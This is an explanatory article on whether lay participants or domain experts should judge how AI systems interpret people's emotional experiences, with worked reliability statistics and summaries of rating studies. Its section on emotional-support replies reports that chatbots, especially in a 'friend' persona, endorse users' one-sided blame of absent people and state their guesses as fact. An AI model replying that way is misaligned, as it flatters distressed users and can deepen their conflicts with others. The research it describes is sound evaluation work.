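# Choosing lay participants or domain experts to judge how AI systems interpret human experience

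## What these studies measure and who the judges are

In a human-subject evaluation of an AI system, people read what the system wrote and answer questions about it. Researchers use these evaluations to measure qualities that automatic tests capture poorly, such as whether a reply to a bereaved person shows empathy, whether advice about a quarrel is fair to both sides, or whether a story seems true to life. The judges may be members of the public or specialists such as therapists and writing teachers. The two groups sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same text, so a study's findings can depend on which group the researchers recruited.

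### How an evaluation runs

Researchers first collect *items*, each an AI output with the context needed to understand it. They recruit *raters* to judge the items by answering one or more questions, often with a *rubric* of written criteria and scale points for scoring. Each question is a proxy for a *construct*, the property the researchers want to measure, such as empathy. The researchers then combine the answers into a score for each item or system, usually by averaging or majority vote.

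*Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023) is a small study of "reflections", the short remarks in which a therapist tells a client how they have understood them. It used 15 reflections spoken by real therapists, 107 written by the language model GPT-2, and 133 written by its stronger successor, GPT-3. The raters were nine specialists in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out the client's own reasons for change, and nine people with no experience of the method. They did not know who or what had produced each reflection. Raters saw the conversation that led up to the reflection, about 14 turns on average, and answered yes or no to whether it made sense and fit what came before. If they answered no, they chose the kind of error from a list of five. Three laypeople and three specialists judged each reflection, and its score from each group was the number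 of yes votes, from 0 to 3.

Wu and colleagues concluded that laypeople can judge coherence in place of specialists. They left open whether GPT-3 could match therapists on empathy, because no one had asked the raters to judge it.

### Who the raters are

Researchers recruit a *lay rater* as a member of the public, without training in the subject being judged. They recruit an *expert rater* for training or professional practice in that subject, so a cardiologist who judges a reply about a family quarrel is a lay rater. They recruit a *lived-experience rater* for having been through the kind of situation the item describes. One person can fit two of these descriptions, as a grief counsellor who has lost a parent might, and their category then depends on why the researchers chose them.

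Where raters were recruited does not determine whether they are lay participants. Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, is a common source of lay raters, but Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, used it to find 180 people who had experienced suicidality or self-harm (52), violence from a partner (50) or substance misuse (78). They used screening questions to check for the experience and exclude anyone still going through it.

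Judgements also differ in whose experience is being interpreted. A *first-party judgement* comes from the person whose experience the AI is interpreting, and a *third-party judgement* comes from an onlooker who reads the exchange. Vowels and colleagues turned their participants' survey answers into short anonymous case descriptions, had language models respond to them, and then asked participants to judge the responses to descriptions based on their own disclosures. This is close to first-party judgement, though the descriptions were not worded quite as the participants would have typed them. If the same people had read strangers' cases instead, they would have been third-party judges with lived experience.

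### One reply and the questions it raises

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her sister missed their mother's memorial, and that this proves the sister never cared. The chatbot answers warmly. It is so sorry, she deserved better, and yes, someone who cared would have been there. A researcher could ask a rater any of the following:

- Is the reply warm in tone?
- Does it accept the woman's version of events?
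- Does missing a memorial prove what she thinks it proves?
- Is the reply fair to the sister, who is not there to explain?
- Does it pick up what the woman feels? Her message is angry, but she may be mostly lonely, or guilty about something of her own.
- Does she feel understood when she reads it?
- Would a grief counsellor call it sound practice?
- Will she be better off for it in a month, or just less likely to ring her sister?
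- Is it better than a reply that comforts her and then asks what else might have kept the sister away?

A reply can score at the top of the scale on the first two questions and at the bottom on the third. If the researcher asks only "How good is this reply, from 1 to 5?", each rater has to choose which of these questions to answer, and the researcher can't tell from the scores which one they chose. A 5 from a lay rater and a 2 from a counsellor may then be answers to different questions.

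Some studies separate raters' opinions of a reply from their judgements about specific behaviours in it. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) used 30 posts from people seeking emotional support and 90 replies from language models, three per post, written in a default voice, as a friend or as a therapist. Lay raters scored how helpful and how desirable each reply was, and used a nine-part rubric to judge whether particular behaviours were present and how severe they were. The study compared the majority vote of the lay raters, about three per reply, with the verdict of two clinically trained raters, using two measures from medical diagnostic testing. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that raters detect, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that they correctly pass. Both require choosing a reference to treat as the truth, and the study chose the clinicians' verdict.

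### Measuring agreement

Before trusting the scores, researchers usually check *inter-rater reliability*, the extent to which different raters give the same items the same scores, beyond what chance would produce. They account for chance because two people answering at random would still match fairly often.

Take ten chatbot replies and two raters, who say whether each reply accepts the user's version of events.

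| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Rater B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

They match on eight replies out of ten, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater said "yes" six times and "no" four times. If they had scattered those answers at random, both would have said "yes" to the same reply with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both "no" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes 0.52 in all. *Kappa* is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above chance:

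kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By a common convention, 0.58 counts as moderate.

Now suppose that nearly every reply accepts the user's version. Each rater says "yes" nine times and "no" once, but their "no" answers fall on different replies. They still match on eight out of ten, but chance agreement has risen to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa drops to −0.11. The raters match as often as before, but with so few replies of one kind, they had almost no chance to show that they could tell the two kinds apart.

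This happened in the counselling study, where the specialists called 82% of GPT-3's reflections coherent but their Fleiss's kappa, which handles more than two raters, was only 0.04. Wu and colleagues also computed Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one half for a yes-or-no question regardless of how often raters choose each answer, and got 0.42. A reader who saw only the 0.04 would think that the specialists had no shared idea of coherence.

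*Alpha*, devised by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing data, and with scales on which a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the table above, alpha is 0.60. It has the same weakness as kappa when one answer dominates. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), pairs of coders checked whether research papers gave their raters' country of birth. Few papers did, so alpha was −0.05 even though the coders agreed 88.7% of the time.

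The *ICC*, or intraclass correlation, suits numerical scores. Ratings of warmth from 1 to 5 vary because some replies are warmer than others, some raters are more generous, and individual quirks add a remainder. The variance from each source is a *variance component*, and in a common version the ICC is the replies' component divided by the total. If the replies contribute 0.6 units of variance, the raters 0.2 and the remainder 0.4, the ICC is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, so half of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between replies. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians rated language models' answers to simulated medical questions. They approved of between 65% and 79% of the answers, depending on the quality they were rating, while the ICC ran from −0.18 to 0.05. ICCs this low mean that the scores barely distinguish better answers from worse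 ones, even though the clinicians approved of most of them.

### Agreeing and being wrong, disagreeing and being clear

None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right about what a person felt. Twenty raters could agree perfectly that the woman who wrote the message about the memorial was angry, even if she would have said she felt guilty.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well onlookers identify the emotions people express in social media posts. They asked 123 people to submit 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each expressed. Six onlookers then marked every post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Each trio decided each emotion by majority vote, with ties only where the researchers had discarded careless answers. Averaged across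 the emotions, the similar onlookers' votes caught 29% of the cases that writers had marked, and the dissimilar onlookers' votes caught 24%. One post that onlookers read badly introduced a pet dove in two cheerful sentences, which gave them few words to go on. Its writer had marked love, excitement and optimism. Some of the shortfall may lie with the writers, several of whom marked "neutral" on posts full of feeling, and Li and colleagues concede that nobody can check a self-report from outside. Still, a majority vote among onlookers is a poor substitute for asking the person.

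Conversely, a group can have a clear preference even when its members often disagree. Say 100 raters compare the chatbot's agreeing reply with one that comforts the woman but questions her conclusion, and 65 prefer the second. Two raters picked at random will agree only about 55% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35). If every pair of replies in the study splits 65 to 35 in the same direction, kappa is zero. Yet 100 coin tosses would hardly ever split so unevenly, so the group clearly prefers the second kind of reply.

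*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports a similar case. Its 52 raters gave 549 ratings on a five-point rubric. Where several raters had scored the same response, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.10, even with near misses counted leniently). Their average ratings still put the study's conditions in the same order as an *LLM judge*, a language model that scored the same responses. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual raters but not an error they all share, so a clear average is better evidence of what this group prefers than of whether the sister cared.

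Low agreement therefore means different things for different questions. Raters may disagree on "Which reply do you prefer?" simply because their preferences differ. A careful reader can check "Does the reply accept her version of events?" against the text, so disagreement on that question suggests that it is vague or that the raters were inattentive.

### Why the choice of raters became pressing

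Using whichever judges were easiest to find long seemed safe, and one early study supports doing so for some questions but did not test it for accuracy. In *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, a 2023 blog post, Reiter recalled a 2009 evaluation of computer-written weather forecasts in which lay and expert judges differed little. The experts were practised readers of forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and both groups scored the texts for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. The researchers then asked only experienced readers about accuracy, because they doubted that anyone else could judge it.

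Reiter, a co-author of the counselling study, argued from its results that non-experts miss more as machine text improves. Lay and specialist scores had a correlation of 0.74 for GPT-2's reflections and 0.44 for GPT-3's. He suggested that the remaining faults may be subtler, or that fluent prose may mislead people who lack training.

The two groups did diverge, but the details only partly fit his explanation. Lay raters were stricter on GPT-3's reflections, passing 65% as coherent, while specialists passed 82%. Much of the difference came from one complaint, "parroting", which lay raters made in 19% of their judgements and specialists in 7%. Repeating a client's words back is part of the technique, so the lay raters were probably objecting to something therapists do on purpose. Correlations also tend to shrink when most items are good, because quality varies less. The study supports the claim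 that the two groups agree less as the text gets better, but whether lay raters then overlook faults or see faults that are not there has to be checked case by case. Researchers have begun to give both groups the same texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) did this for fiction, with 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers.

In two reviews, only a minority of user studies had recruited domain experts. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, mostly from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, while 8.8% used experts in the subject of the images and 16.2% gave no information about their participants. Lay participants suited many of these studies, since 69.1% used general collections of images that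 anyone can classify. The figures still suggest that researchers recruit laypeople by default when a study doesn't require either group. In language research, *SPHERE* (2025) found that three of 13 papers with user evaluations had recruited domain experts.

Mental health is a partial exception. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers and found that about half had no human evaluation. Most of the evaluations in the other papers involved at least some mental health experts, but 29% involved none.

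Those experts' level of expertise is harder to establish. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in language research from 2018 to 2025. Authors gave some information about their raters' expertise in 86.5% of the tasks, but mentioned training for the task in only 18.7%. In a smaller set of papers coded by hand, two coders reading the same description assigned the raters the same level of expertise only 52.1% of the time (alpha = 0.35).

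## Stating the claim and deciding whose judgement can settle it

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should write down the claim they want the study to support and ask who could know whether it is true. "The chatbot understands grieving people" is too vague, because a high score for warmth, a correct guess at an emotion and a clinician's approval could each be taken as support for it, and the same reply might meet only one of these standards.

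Take the chatbot's reply to the woman whose sister missed their mother's memorial. A researcher might want to claim any of these:

1. She felt understood.
2. The AI named her feelings correctly.
3. The reply endorses her reading of her sister.
4. The reply is good for her.
5. The public finds such replies acceptable.

No single kind of rater can settle all five. When researchers can't reach the best-placed judge, such as the writer of a message in an old archive, they can use a substitute, but they have to reword the claim to match what the substitute can judge. Strangers' ratings can support "strangers expected her to feel understood", which may still be worth knowing.

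### What she felt

Only the woman can say whether she felt understood. Researchers often ask onlookers how empathetic the reply is instead, and onlookers answer from their own impression of it, perhaps mixed with a guess at hers. Feeling understood also differs from being read correctly. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links...*, point out that people often can't tell how accurately someone has read them and may feel understood for other reasons, such as the other person's efforts to find common ground. So the chatbot could miss the woman's guilt and still leave her feeling understood.

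She is also the best judge of whether the AI named her feelings correctly, though her judgement is easier to challenge here. Most philosophers think that people have *privileged access* to their own minds, meaning that they know what they think and feel more securely than they know other things, and by a method that nobody else can use. Few if any think this makes people infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), revised in November 2026, gives the example of Kate, who wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother because her therapist tells her so. A chatbot that tells the woman she is angry could mislead her in the same way, which is a good reason to record her feelings before she reads the reply.

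A participant can be wrong about what she feels, but others still owe her deference when she says what it is. Some philosophers attribute to Wittgenstein the view that this authority comes from social practice. On that view, someone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't" has misunderstood how people talk to each other about their minds. In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, Winokur (2021) distinguishes this authority from self-knowledge. A study that scores the AI against a participant's report therefore measures agreement with what she said, and calling that agreement accuracy requires a further assumption.

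Doubts about self-knowledge apply more to why a person felt guilty than to whether she did. Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves much as they know others, with the advantage of always being there to watch. Even on his view, she has far more to go on than a rater who has read one message. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977 that people often misidentify what influenced them. In one study, participants praised the quality of the product they had chosen, although the products were identical and its position had apparently swayed them. Wilson later accepted that such results concern the unconscious sources of decisions and leave open how well people know their current states.

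Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, doubts introspective reports more broadly, and nobody has an independent instrument to test whether he is right. Even brain scans can detect pain only after researchers have matched scans to what people say they feel. These sceptics question how far to trust a person's own report, which is still the best evidence available, but none of them gives a reason to prefer a stranger's guess.

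The timing of self-ratings may also matter. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) compared two collections of recorded speech using a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the first, people rated their feelings just after speaking. Their agreement with onlookers was about 0.3 on how pleasant the feeling was and slightly below zero on how calm or excited they were. In the second, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and agreement rose to 0.78 and 0.56. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains the difference. If so, people who review their own words judge themselves partly as an onlooker would. But the second collection used acted conversations, which may have made the emotions easier to see.

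### How well strangers read an author

The most direct evidence on replacing her with onlookers is the study by Li and colleagues, in which authors and onlookers labelled the emotions in the authors' social media posts. Everyone worked from screenshots of posts up to a year old. Some onlookers matched the author in age group, gender and race, and others did not. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also did the task, and their answers were combined by majority vote.

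Li and colleagues treated the author's labels as correct. They scored each group on sensitivity and on *precision*, the share of the group's labels that matched the author's. *F1* combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Readers | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 with 28 labels | F1 with seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched onlookers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Unmatched onlookers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
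| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Agreement with the author (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, for both people and models. Both did better on anger, love and sadness and worst on realisation, relief and approval. Matching readers to authors produced a statistically significant improvement, but it was tiny compared with the remaining gap. The models identified more of the authors' emotions without losing precision, though matched readers equalled or beat them on grief, sadness and curiosity.

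Some of the gap comes from vocabulary, since one person may choose "admiration" where another chooses "approval". Merging the labels into seven broad groups, such as joy and anger, removed that problem and raised every score, but onlookers still scored less than half the maximum. Some of the gap may also come from the authors' own labels. The researchers thought 9.2% of these could not reasonably fit the post, but kept them because a strange label might still be true. The authors were also judging what a post expressed, sometimes long after writing it, so their labels are not a direct record of what they felt at the time.

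These results cast doubt on the idea that anyone can read "ordinary" experience. Ordinary readers judged ordinary posts, and they did very well where the writer had used words like "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts with few emotional words, and on many posts from Reddit discussions they couldn't see. Readers can recover ordinary experience when the writer has put it into words, but a similar background does little to help them fill in what the writer left out. Li and colleagues didn't test clinicians or other trained readers, so their study doesn't show whether training helps. A clinician shown the same screenshot wouldn't have seen the rest of the conversation either.

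*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in customer-service chats, where outside readers marked some messages as neutral although their senders had reported annoyance. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) gives a more favourable result for a model. GPT-4o's anger scores, averaged over a whole dispute, correlated at 0.54 with the disputants' own reports of frustration. But the model scored anger rather than frustration, and an average over a long dispute can track someone's general mood even if the model misidentifies what they felt at each point.

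The memorial message may be an easier case than most. El-Tawil and colleagues found that models trained on onlookers' labels predicted speakers' own ratings of pleasantness only modestly in the spontaneous recordings, at about 0.3. For passages that mattered a great deal to the speaker, the better models reached 0.6 to 0.8. (A language model decided which passages mattered, and the researchers checked a tenth of its decisions for obvious errors.) So a reader can probably tell that the woman feels bad. But anger, loneliness and guilt all feel bad, and a reply based on the wrong one is still a misreading.

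### Is everyone an expert on ordinary experience?

Having authority over one's own experience is different from being skilled at interpreting someone else's. A rater who has lost a mother has authority over what that loss was like for them, but they need skill at reading other people to judge whether an AI has understood someone else correctly. Defending lay raters on the grounds that nearly everyone has quarrelled with a relative or lost someone, and is therefore an expert on such things, confuses the two.

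Psychologists call the second thing *empathic accuracy*. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* describes a method in which a person reports what they were thinking and feeling at a particular moment, and onlookers are scored on how closely their guesses match that report. Hodges and colleagues note that the person's own report more or less has to be the standard, because thoughts and feelings are subjective.

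In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) found that people were less accurate at reading the emotions of someone describing a bad experience if they had been through something similar themselves. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result held in all four of their studies, in which a total of 803 participants watched videos of people describing events such as a fight with a parent and rated the speaker's emotions. Participants who had been through something similar found the videos more upsetting, which explained part of the effect. In another of the studies, accuracy fell further when participants first had to think about how they would have reacted themselves.

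This is a correlation, and researchers can't randomly assign past experiences. In the first study, the speakers also rated their own emotions about a year after filming, and the question about similar experience included experiences of someone the participant knew. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that shared experience qualifies a rater. Members of a lived-experience panel may know things that other raters don't, but they are still third parties to this woman's feelings.

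Telling raters to imagine themselves in her place doesn't solve the problem either. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments, on tasks from reading faces to predicting a spouse's preferences, and found that this instruction did not consistently improve accuracy. Sometimes it only made people more confident. When the researchers described tests of social judgement to 336 people, about two thirds predicted that the instruction would make participants more accurate. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy. *Through a looking glass darkly* also recommends asking directly, and adds that people mostly can't tell when they are using a method that works. A rater's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have understood her.

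Having felt an emotion may, however, help a person recognise it, at least when the task is to name an expression. In *Associations between Feeling and Judging the Emotions of Happiness and Fear*, people who reported very weak experiences of happiness or fear were worse at recognising that emotion in a face. General knowledge of a group helps too. In *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, 161 people guessed the thoughts of new mothers, and guesses that fitted the common picture of new mothers were more accurate, especially when the mother's actual thought also fitted it. Raters reading a message about a memorial probably draw on similar knowledge of what bereaved people tend to feel. It serves them well unless the writer feels something else, which is when researchers most need to know whether the AI detected the difference.

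None of this means that experts should settle the question. Hodges and colleagues report only limited evidence that some people are consistently better than others at reading different people's thoughts and feelings. They describe an early study in which people read someone close to them better than strangers did, because they knew what that person was talking about. A grief counsellor who has worked with the woman for a year has that kind of knowledge, but a counsellor who reads a single anonymous exchange doesn't, and their training may be of little help on the narrow question of what she felt.

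A more modest version of the argument holds. Everyone is an authority on their own reactions, including their reaction to a chatbot's reply, and for some claims that is the authority a study needs.

### What the reply does and whether it helps

Whether the reply endorses the woman's reading of her sister depends on the words of the exchange, so the researchers don't need to consult either sister. They need readers who will apply a written definition carefully, and training in that definition matters more than the readers' profession. The definition has to deal with replies such as "I can see why it felt that way", which accepts the feeling without accepting the conclusion.

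The usual substitutes are the woman's own approval and lay ratings of overall quality. She already believes that her sister didn't care, so a response that endorses this belief may simply seem accurate to her. Lay raters have less at stake, but they often miss endorsement, and a question about overall quality gives them no reason to look for it.

Whether she has read her sister correctly is a separate question, and the sister is the best person to answer it. The sister may have been ill, or unable to face the memorial, or she may not have cared. No panel can work that out from the message, however well qualified its members are. They can say at most that the reply treats an open question as settled.

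Nobody is well placed on the day to judge the claim that the reply is good for her. The researchers would have to find out some weeks later how she is doing and whether she has spoken to her sister, and compare her with similar people who received a different reply. Without the comparison, they could credit the chatbot with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Clinicians' ratings are a common substitute for measuring benefit. A clinician can judge whether the reply fits accepted practice, which is worth establishing, but can only predict whether it will help. The user's satisfaction is another substitute, and research on psychotherapy suggests that it carries some information. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and how well clients did, which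 corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Clients', observers' and therapists' impressions of empathy all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy did. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Empathy* (2011), clients' and observers' impressions also predicted outcomes better than the therapists' own.

So if she felt understood, that is a modestly good sign, perhaps a better one than the AI identifying her feelings precisely. But this evidence comes from human therapists, and clients who are already improving may look more kindly on the person treating them. With a chatbot, she may also feel understood because it agreed with her about her sister, and that agreement may keep the two sisters apart.

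### What the public accepts

"The public finds such replies acceptable" is a claim about many people's reactions, and each person can report their own. The best judge is a representative sample of that public, with each member answering for themselves. Researchers often use whoever is available and ask, in effect, whether people in general would accept the reply, so participants guess at others' reactions rather than report their own.

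Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, measured the difference using AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people through Prolific, balanced by gender, age group and ethnicity, and showed each of them about 50 images with the prompts that had produced them. Participants rated each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

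| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

Every group of raters thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. If the raters had taken "others" to mean people like their fellow raters, and had judged them correctly, the average ratings for themselves and for others would have been about equal. Either they overestimated how sensitive other people are, or they had someone more vulnerable in mind, such as a child or a person who had survived violence. The researchers never said who the "others" were, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

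The gap also varied between groups. It was smaller for women than for men, and this difference barely changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so women were not simply reacting to pictures of women. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the groups were imagining different people or making different assumptions about the same people. For one image, whose prompt involved a racial slur against Black people, every Black rater chose "safe" and every other rater chose "unsafe". This is only one image, but a panel without Black raters would have unanimously labelled it unsafe.

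The same confusion can arise with the memorial reply. When asked whether it is acceptable, a rater may think of themselves, this woman, or a more fragile user who might cut off their family. These are all reasonable people to worry about, but averaging the answers doesn't show whether the reply is acceptable for any one of them.

### Matching the claim to the judge

The last column gives the sentence that a study can still support if the researchers have to use the substitute.

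| Claim | Best-placed judge | Usual substitute | Error the substitute brings | What the substitute can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She felt understood | The woman, soon after reading the reply | Onlookers' ratings of empathy | Records a stranger's impression in place of hers | Onlookers found the reply empathetic |
| The AI named her feelings correctly | The woman, reporting her feelings before she sees the reply | Labels from onlookers, clinicians or language models | Misses what she felt but didn't put into words | The AI's reading matches what others infer from the message |
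| The reply endorses her reading of her sister | Readers with training in a written definition | Her approval, or lay ratings of overall quality | Mistakes agreement for accuracy or support | She, or the raters, liked the reply |
| The reply is good for her | Her later outcomes, against those of similar people who got a different reply | Clinicians' ratings, or her satisfaction on the day | Treats a forecast or a moment's comfort as a result | Clinicians consider it sound practice, or she was glad of it |
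| The public finds such replies acceptable | A representative sample of that public, answering for themselves | Available raters or experts, guessing what others would accept | Measures an audience that each rater has imagined | These raters expect others to accept such replies |

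## How the groups differ on emotional support

Lay and expert raters usually agree on which of two replies to a distressed person sounds warmer. They agree less on whether a reply sides with the person in a quarrel when the AI has only that person's account. *What Users Cannot See* is the most direct study of this difference. Its main finding is that lay raters often miss when a reply takes sides, but this is based on few cases and only two experts.

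### Soothe, Reframe and Endorse

The researchers worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine things that a supportive reply might do, then checked which tended to occur together across 8,930 replies. They found three groups, which they named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The last column shows how each might look in a reply to the woman whose sister missed their mother's memorial.

| Group | What the reply does | Example |
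|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Accepts her feelings, calms her, affirms her worth | "Of course that hurt." |
| Reframe | Offers another interpretation, explains a psychological pattern, disputes her view of who is to blame | "Some people stay away from memorials because they can't face them." |
| Endorse | States her guesses about motives or the future as fact, agrees about who is to blame, raises the emotional temperature | "Someone who cared would have been there." |

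Endorse was almost unrelated to Soothe (correlation 0.04) and Reframe (−0.10). A very comforting reply is therefore about as likely as a cooler one to endorse the woman's view of her sister, so researchers can't use a rating of warmth to check for endorsement.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as the writer's close friend and once as their licensed therapist. Replies in both personas soothed more than the default replies. Friend replies also endorsed more and reframed slightly less than the default, while therapist replies endorsed less and reframed more. Friend replies stated the writer's guesses as fact 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies did, and agreed with the writer about blame 7 points more often.

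Those figures come from two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, which scored every reply. To check them, two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 replies without knowing which persona had produced each one. Another 94 American adults, recruited through Prolific, each read one post and its three replies. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that a language model had written the replies. Both groups rated the strength of each behaviour they found on a scale from 1 to 4, and the lay raters used an adapted version of the rubric.

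| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lay rater with another (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| One expert with the other (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average with expert average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen with expert average (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with expert average (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sensitivity of lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
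| Specificity of lay majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |

For the last two rows, the researchers counted individual behaviours, so one reply could contain up to three cases of Endorse. They treated a behaviour as present only if both experts had marked it. That gave 30 cases of Endorse, of which the lay majority identified 18, or 60%.

Lay raters also found the personas about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.73 for the default voice, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Raters identified the correct persona 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that evaluations based on preference can miss when a reply that sounds supportive reinforces a one-sided account.

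### How far to trust the blind spot

The 12 cases that lay raters missed are hard to dismiss. Two experts had independently marked each one, so they were presumably among the clearer examples, and the lay raters' rubric included a direct question about the behaviour.

But with only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from 42% to 75%. That range includes the 67% for Reframe, so the study doesn't establish that lay people find endorsement harder to spot than reframing.

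The specificity figures also suggest another reading. A lay majority can catch many cases simply by saying "yes" a lot, so it helps to subtract the share of absent behaviours that it wrongly reported from the share of present ones that it caught. The result, known as Youden's index, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement:

- Soothe: 0.86 − 0.41 = 0.45
- Reframe: 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47
- Endorse: 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46

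On this measure, lay majorities told present from absent about equally well for all three, but they said "yes" more readily for some than for others. They reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none, and they were much more cautious about reporting endorsement. If that caution explains most of the misses, researchers could flag a reply when any one of three raters reports endorsement, which would produce more false alarms, or correct the total for the share of cases that lay raters miss. A single lay rater is still of little use here, with an ICC of 0.08.

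The experts are an unreliable standard on this question too. Their kappa of 0.40 for Endorse has an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, and the lay average agreed with the expert average at 0.41. Averaging removes noise, and the two experts were compared with each other without it, so the similar figures don't show that a lay panel is as good as an expert. But with only two experts, nobody can say how often a third counsellor would have agreed with the lay raters.

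The groups differed in practice as well as expertise, since each expert scored 60 replies and each lay rater scored three. In the original rubric, raters score a behaviour's strength only after deciding that it is present, yet the lowest strength for stating guesses as fact is labelled "No endorsement". The example given is a reply that says "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate." A rater who follows the rubric closely could count this as endorsement, although most readers would say that it avoids endorsing anything.

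*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a median kappa of only 0.20 between crowdworkers and experts, compared with 0.60 between language models and experts. Neither training the crowdworkers nor combining their scores raised their agreement to the experts' level. However, there was some evidence that crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to the empathy that people seeking support had perceived. This may be only because crowdworkers and support seekers both rated generously. But if the claim is that people felt cared for, a lay panel's disagreement with experts isn't necessarily a fault.

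The equal helpfulness scores are weaker evidence of a blind spot among lay raters than they seem. Even if lay raters had taken off a full point every time a reply stated a guess as fact or agreed about blame, friend replies would have lost only about 0.2 points relative to therapist replies, assuming these behaviours differed between the personas by the same 13 and 7 percentage points as in the larger set. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any gap under 0.5 points as equivalent. Comparing helpfulness scores for replies that endorse and replies that don't would be a more informative test. Nobody asked the experts how helpful the replies were, so it is also unclear whether they would have preferred the therapist.

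The LLM judges matched the experts on Endorse better than the lay average did, which is encouraging for anyone who needs to screen thousands of replies. However, the researchers chose the 60 replies to cover the full range of Qwen's Endorse scores, and agreement tends to be higher when a sample contains many clear cases at both ends. Language models may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies.

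The study did not measure how the replies affected people. The researchers think that endorsement could keep a quarrel going, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and that agreement can be right when someone really has treated the writer badly. When a lay panel misses endorsement, it misses a feature of the text that will be harmless in some replies. A low count of endorsement from a lay panel doesn't show that there was little of it.

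### Compassion and empathy

Lay people and clinicians have both mostly rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 lay participants. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by a human reply and one from GPT-4, and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5. In two of the experiments, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

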